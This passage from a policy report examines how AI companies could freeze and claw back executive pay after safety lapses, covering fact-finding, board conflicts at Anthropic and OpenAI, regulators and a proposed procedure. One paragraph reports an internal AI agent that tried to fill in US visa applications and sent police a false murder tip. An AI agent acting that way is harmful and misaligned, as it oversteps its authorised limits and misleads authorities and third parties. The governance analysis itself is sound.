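Even when the trigger for forfeiture is clear, an executive loses no pay until someone decides that it occurred. Suppose an engineer at an AI company reports in March that the head of research ran a new model for three weeks without the monitoring required by the safety framework. Several people must then act before the head of research loses any pay.

| Job | Who usually does it at a large bank | What can go wrong |
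|---|---|---|
| Establish the facts | Internal investigators or an outside law firm | The people under investigation may control the records |
| Recommend a cut | Risk, compliance and personnel staff | They may work for the executive concerned |
| Decide | The board's pay committee | Its members may have approved the decision that failed |
| Hear an appeal | Other directors, then a court | A court case can take years |
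| Recover the pay | The company's lawyers | The executive may have spent the money |

The company holds most of the evidence and may not look at it for months. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal AI agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the authorities learned of the incidents months later, apparently because Anthropic had only recently found them in its logs.

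Meanwhile, pay keeps vesting. The RSUs that Dario Amodei received in June 2025 vest quarterly, and at the $83 offer price each instalment is worth:

1,717,000 / 12 × $83 = $11.9 million

For an executive with the same award, two instalments would vest during a six-month investigation unless the company could freeze them. If they vested, the company would need clawback to recover almost $24 million that it could otherwise have cancelled.

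### Company boards

The board's pay committee is the natural choice to decide whether senior executives forfeit pay, because it already sets their pay. But its members may not be independent enough to take it away.

#### Anthropic

Financial Express (2026) reports that Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, chairs Anthropic's compensation committee, which oversees executive pay. He also sits on the board's safety and risk committee. Its only other member is Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

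This overlap helps because Narasimhan will hear about safety problems directly, so the compensation committee cannot easily overlook them when it sets pay. The Financial Stability Board's standards ask banks' pay and risk committees to work closely together for the same reason. He also runs a company in a heavily regulated industry, where skipping a required test is a familiar failure.

If the safety committee had reviewed a decision that led to a serious lapse, or should have noticed the problem, Narasimhan would be judging his own oversight. He might excuse the executive or blame her to protect himself. The overlap therefore makes sense for setting pay but not for taking it away. He should step aside from any forfeiture involving a decision his safety committee reviewed, and someone outside both committees should establish the facts.

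The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have fewer financial conflicts than the company's outside directors, who will receive stock awards worth $325,000 a year from 2027. Trustees receive a fixed $400,000 a year, or $425,000 for the chair. They may not own Anthropic shares, and their pay cannot depend on the company's profits or actions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the trust's main power is to elect and remove most of the directors. It has no publicly known power over executive pay, but it could replace directors who refused to act after a serious lapse.

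The trust fully controls only three of the seven board seats. To appoint or remove the director in its fourth seat, it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor quoted in DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, describes the committee as founder-controlled. Its members include Daniela Amodei, the company's president and one of the executives whose pay might be in question.

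The founders' 50.1 percent of the vote lets them elect the other three directors. It does not let them reverse a pay decision directly, because under Delaware law the directors run the company. A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so Dario and Daniela Amodei would need two more founders to agree with them.

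In an extreme dispute, the founders could also try to dissolve the trust. HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that this requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor and critic of bonuses tied to social goals, told its reporters that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a fight over safety. A dispute over a founder's pay might unite them in the same way, especially if employees feared for their own equity.

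Anthropic's safety framework creates another conflict. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the framework, normally decide whether risk assessments and release plans are adequate. But Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the board and the trust must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' systems posing similar risks anyway. If such a release went wrong, the directors and trustees would be judging a decision they had approved.

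Outsiders have little power to make the board act. To enforce the trust's terms, investors must hold at least 10 percent of a defined group of voting shares for a year, a stake worth tens of billions of dollars. Under Delaware law, shareholders with at least $2 million of stock can sue the directors of a listed public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit with the interests of people the company affects. They would struggle to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision in which they have no personal interest. People harmed by a model cannot bring this kind of suit unless they own shares.

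Public benefit status helps directors who want to act, because they can justify losing a valuable executive by citing the interests of people outside the company. They could also use the same freedom to justify doing nothing. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

#### OpenAI

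OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has clearer power over releases. The four-person panel can halt the release of a model it finds unsafe, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said it could ask for a delay until the company had reduced specific risks. Sam Altman left the committee in 2024.

In October 2025, OpenAI made agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that reinforced the committee's position. The agreements were a condition of the restructuring that gave investors and staff ordinary shares. OpenAI promised that safety and security decisions would come before financial considerations. Kolter would sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he could observe all the company's board meetings. The committee's other three members also sat on OpenAI's board.

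O'Brien does not mention the committee having any power over pay. The promise to put safety first might not give it that power either, since deciding how much pay an executive should lose after a lapse is not clearly a safety decision. The committee could still establish whether an executive released a model against its instructions. Kolter would be a more credible witness to this than a director who had backed the release, because he is not on the company's board.

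Secrecy is the main obstacle. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes, because its proceedings are confidential. If an executive ignored the committee and the board let her keep her pay, the public might never find out.

### Evaluators and auditors as fact-finders

An outside evaluator or auditor can establish facts without setting anyone's pay. In the example of the unmonitored model, she could report when the monitoring stopped, who approved this, what they knew and whether the framework allowed it. The directors would then decide how much pay to take. This division gives each group the work it is suited to, because an engineer can read the logs but has no special insight into whether a fair penalty is $2 million or $10 million.

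Publishing the evaluator's findings makes it harder for a committee to avoid deciding whether pay is forfeited. Without them, the committee could quietly conclude that a lapse was minor. That would be more difficult after a published finding that the model ran for three weeks without monitoring. To protect the evaluator, the contract should prevent the company from ending her appointment because of her findings.

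Staff may stop talking to evaluators whose reports can cost their colleagues money. Aviation has dealt with this problem by separating safety investigations from decisions about blame. US law bars anyone suing for damages after a crash from using the official accident investigators' report as evidence. An AI company could similarly keep its everyday evaluators out of pay cases and appoint a separate investigator when a trigger may have occurred. The investigator could use the same logs but would have to conduct her own interviews.

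### What regulators can do now

US regulators have no general power to take an AI executive's pay because of a safety failure. The SEC can use section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act only after a restatement. If executives deceived investors about safety, the SEC can also sue them for fraud, seek the profits they made from the fraud and try to bar them from running listed companies. It could not bring such a case over a reckless release that involved no deception.

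State attorneys general can seek civil penalties from a developer that breaks California's safety law or, from 2027, New York's or Illinois's, but these laws do not cover executive pay. A company could agree to conditions on pay in a settlement, as companies did under the Justice Department's pilot. The attorneys general had unusual leverage over OpenAI because states supervise charities and a nonprofit controlled the company, but they lack it over developers without a nonprofit parent.

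The closest US precedent for recovery by a regulator is in the Dodd-Frank Act. If the government takes over a large failing financial firm through the Act's special process, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can recover two years of pay from executives who were substantially responsible for the failure. The agency has never used this power. In 2023 a Senate committee voted 21–2 for a bill to extend recovery to executives of failed banks, but Congress did not pass it.

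Even in the UK, the bank decides whether to apply malus or clawback, and the regulator supervises how it does so. A similar law for AI companies would need to require deferral, define the triggers, cover replacement awards from new employers and give a regulator power to review decisions. A regulator would need explicit authority to order forfeiture itself. A Swiss court rejected the government's pay cuts at Credit Suisse because the government lacked that authority.

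#### Proposals in Congress

As of late November 2026, no one appears to have publicly proposed regulating AI executives' pay. Press accounts of the main federal bills describe audits, shutdowns and criminal penalties, but no rules on deferral or forfeiture.

The Frontier Act is the most useful starting point for such a rule. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the act would require audits of AI developers, let a Commerce Department official license independent assessors, and allow the commerce secretary to suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A licensed assessor's finding could be the factual basis for forfeiting pay.

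A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would punish executives much more severely, banning superintelligence and setting prison terms of up to 20 years for breaking the ban (Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Prosecutors would have to prove a crime, so the threat of prison would not cover an ordinary breach of a safety framework.

Senators have also discussed a duty of care that would require developers to show that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that part of the plan would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. A trigger that depends on a state regulator's action could then become useless, which is another reason for a pay contract to use its own definitions.

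Regulation by an industry body might suit pay better. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. AI companies would fund the new body and share its board with independent directors, and a government agency would supervise it. The proposal covers safety requirements, not pay, but with legal authority such a body could set the same forfeiture terms for every developer, so that none could attract staff by offering softer ones. FINRA also has a panel to hear disputed cases, and brokers can appeal its decisions first within FINRA and then to the SEC. A reasonable worry, which the proposal acknowledges, is that AI companies would control their own regulator.

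### Discretion or a default cut

Most malus policies let the board decide whether to cut pay. Under a default rule, the executive would instead lose a set part of the award unless the board published its reasons for taking less.

Suppose again that an executive with $20 million of unvested pay could gain $5 million by skipping safety tests, and that the lapse has a 65 percent chance of being discovered within seven years. Suppose also that a board with full discretion can cancel all of that pay but acts only a quarter of the time. Under a default rule, the executive loses half, and the board lets the rule apply 80 percent of the time.

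| Rule | Pay taken | Chance that it is taken | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | $20 million | 25% | $3.3 million |
| Default | $10 million | 80% | $5.2 million |

Only the default rule makes running the tests the better choice for her. The 80 percent figure is an assumption, but the example shows why a smaller, more certain cut can deter better than a larger one that boards rarely impose.

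Rule 10D-1 is already a strict default, but it works partly because accountants can calculate the overpayment. The drafters of a safety rule would have to choose what fraction of pay is forfeited, and any fraction will be too harsh in some cases and too lenient in others.

A board could also avoid the default by denying that a trigger occurred, so someone else should make that finding. Published reasons might help victims sue the company, so its lawyers would prefer vague ones. The company could leave out details that would prejudice a court case, provided it gave the full reasons to a body that could challenge them. At Anthropic, that body could be the trust, though an outside arbitrator would be better if the trust had approved the decision that went wrong.

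Publishing the board's reasons matters most when someone can act on them. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but the trust could read the reasons and replace the directors it controls. At OpenAI, the nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

### Cutting one person's pay or the whole team's

After an individual finding, only the people held responsible for the lapse lose pay. This seems fairer, but it depends on evidence about who knew what. Junior staff leave detailed records, while senior people may set an impossible deadline and never discuss the tests that staff skip to meet it. The last person to sign a form can therefore lose pay while the executive who made the lapse likely keeps theirs. UK banks' reluctance to cut senior managers' pay suggests this is a real danger.

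As a partial remedy, Sharma proposes requiring that anyone who overrides a safety pause be named, with their reasons, before the release. An investigator would then know who made the decision even if nobody recorded the discussions that led to it.

A collective cut takes pay from the whole leadership team because of the positions they hold. Goldman Sachs made one after the 1MDB scandal. This approach avoids a long argument over blame and gives executives a reason to watch one another. Suppose eight executives each have $20 million unvested, and a collective cut for a serious lapse would take 10 percent, or $2 million, from each. If the lapse has a 65 percent chance of being discovered, and discovery has a 50 percent chance of leading to a cut, each executive's expected loss is $650,000. That would not deter an executive who gains $5 million from the lapse, but it might persuade a colleague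 who gains nothing from it to object.

The fairness objection to a collective cut is that an executive can lose $2 million for a decision she opposed or never heard about. The cut also gives all eight executives a reason to keep the lapse secret.

Combining the two approaches would reduce both problems. A small collective cut could apply to everyone whose job included approving or overseeing the decision, and a larger individual cut to anyone an investigator found responsible. An executive who objected in writing beforehand, or promptly reported the lapse, would be exempt from the collective cut. Some executives might write objections only to protect their pay, but even those objections would alert the board before the release.

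### A minimum procedure

A fair procedure must allow a decision before the pay vests and give the executive enough time to defend herself. The deadlines below are suggestions for a serious case of ordinary complexity.

| Days after the report | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 | The company freezes the unvested awards of executives who may be responsible |
| 14 | It tells them the allegation, the trigger and the most they could lose |
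| 120 | An outside investigator gives her findings to the executives and the board |
| 150 | The executives respond at a hearing, with a lawyer the company pays for |
| 180 | Directors who had no part in the decision set the forfeiture |
| 210 | The board publishes its reasons if it takes less than the default |
| 270 | An independent panel finishes any appeal, and the company publishes the outcome |

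The freeze has to start before anyone has proved the allegation, so an executive could misuse it by falsely accusing a critic. It should therefore cover only people with authority over model releases or safeguards, and an outside lawyer should confirm within days that the allegation has some basis.

The freeze should end after 270 days unless an independent arbitrator extends it, for example because prosecutors have asked the company to wait. Without a limit, a company could freeze an executive's wealth indefinitely to buy her silence. If the investigation clears her, she should receive her shares at once, with compensation for the delay.

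Many equity plans make the pay committee's interpretation final, which would leave an executive with little chance on appeal. A forfeiture contract should instead send disputes to a panel that neither side controls. The panel could ask whether the trigger occurred and whether the amount was proportionate, without repeating the investigation. The company should publish the result even if the parties settle, since a confidential settlement could return most of the money to the executive.

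Staff who report problems need protection from the start. The company should hide their identity from the executives under investigation wherever it can, and never freeze or cancel their equity for making a report in good faith. Retaliation against them should itself trigger forfeiture. Staff also need to know these rules before they report anything. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked Anthropic about its whistleblowing policy in 2025, the company replied that it expected "to share more publicly in the near future" (*FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic*, 2025).
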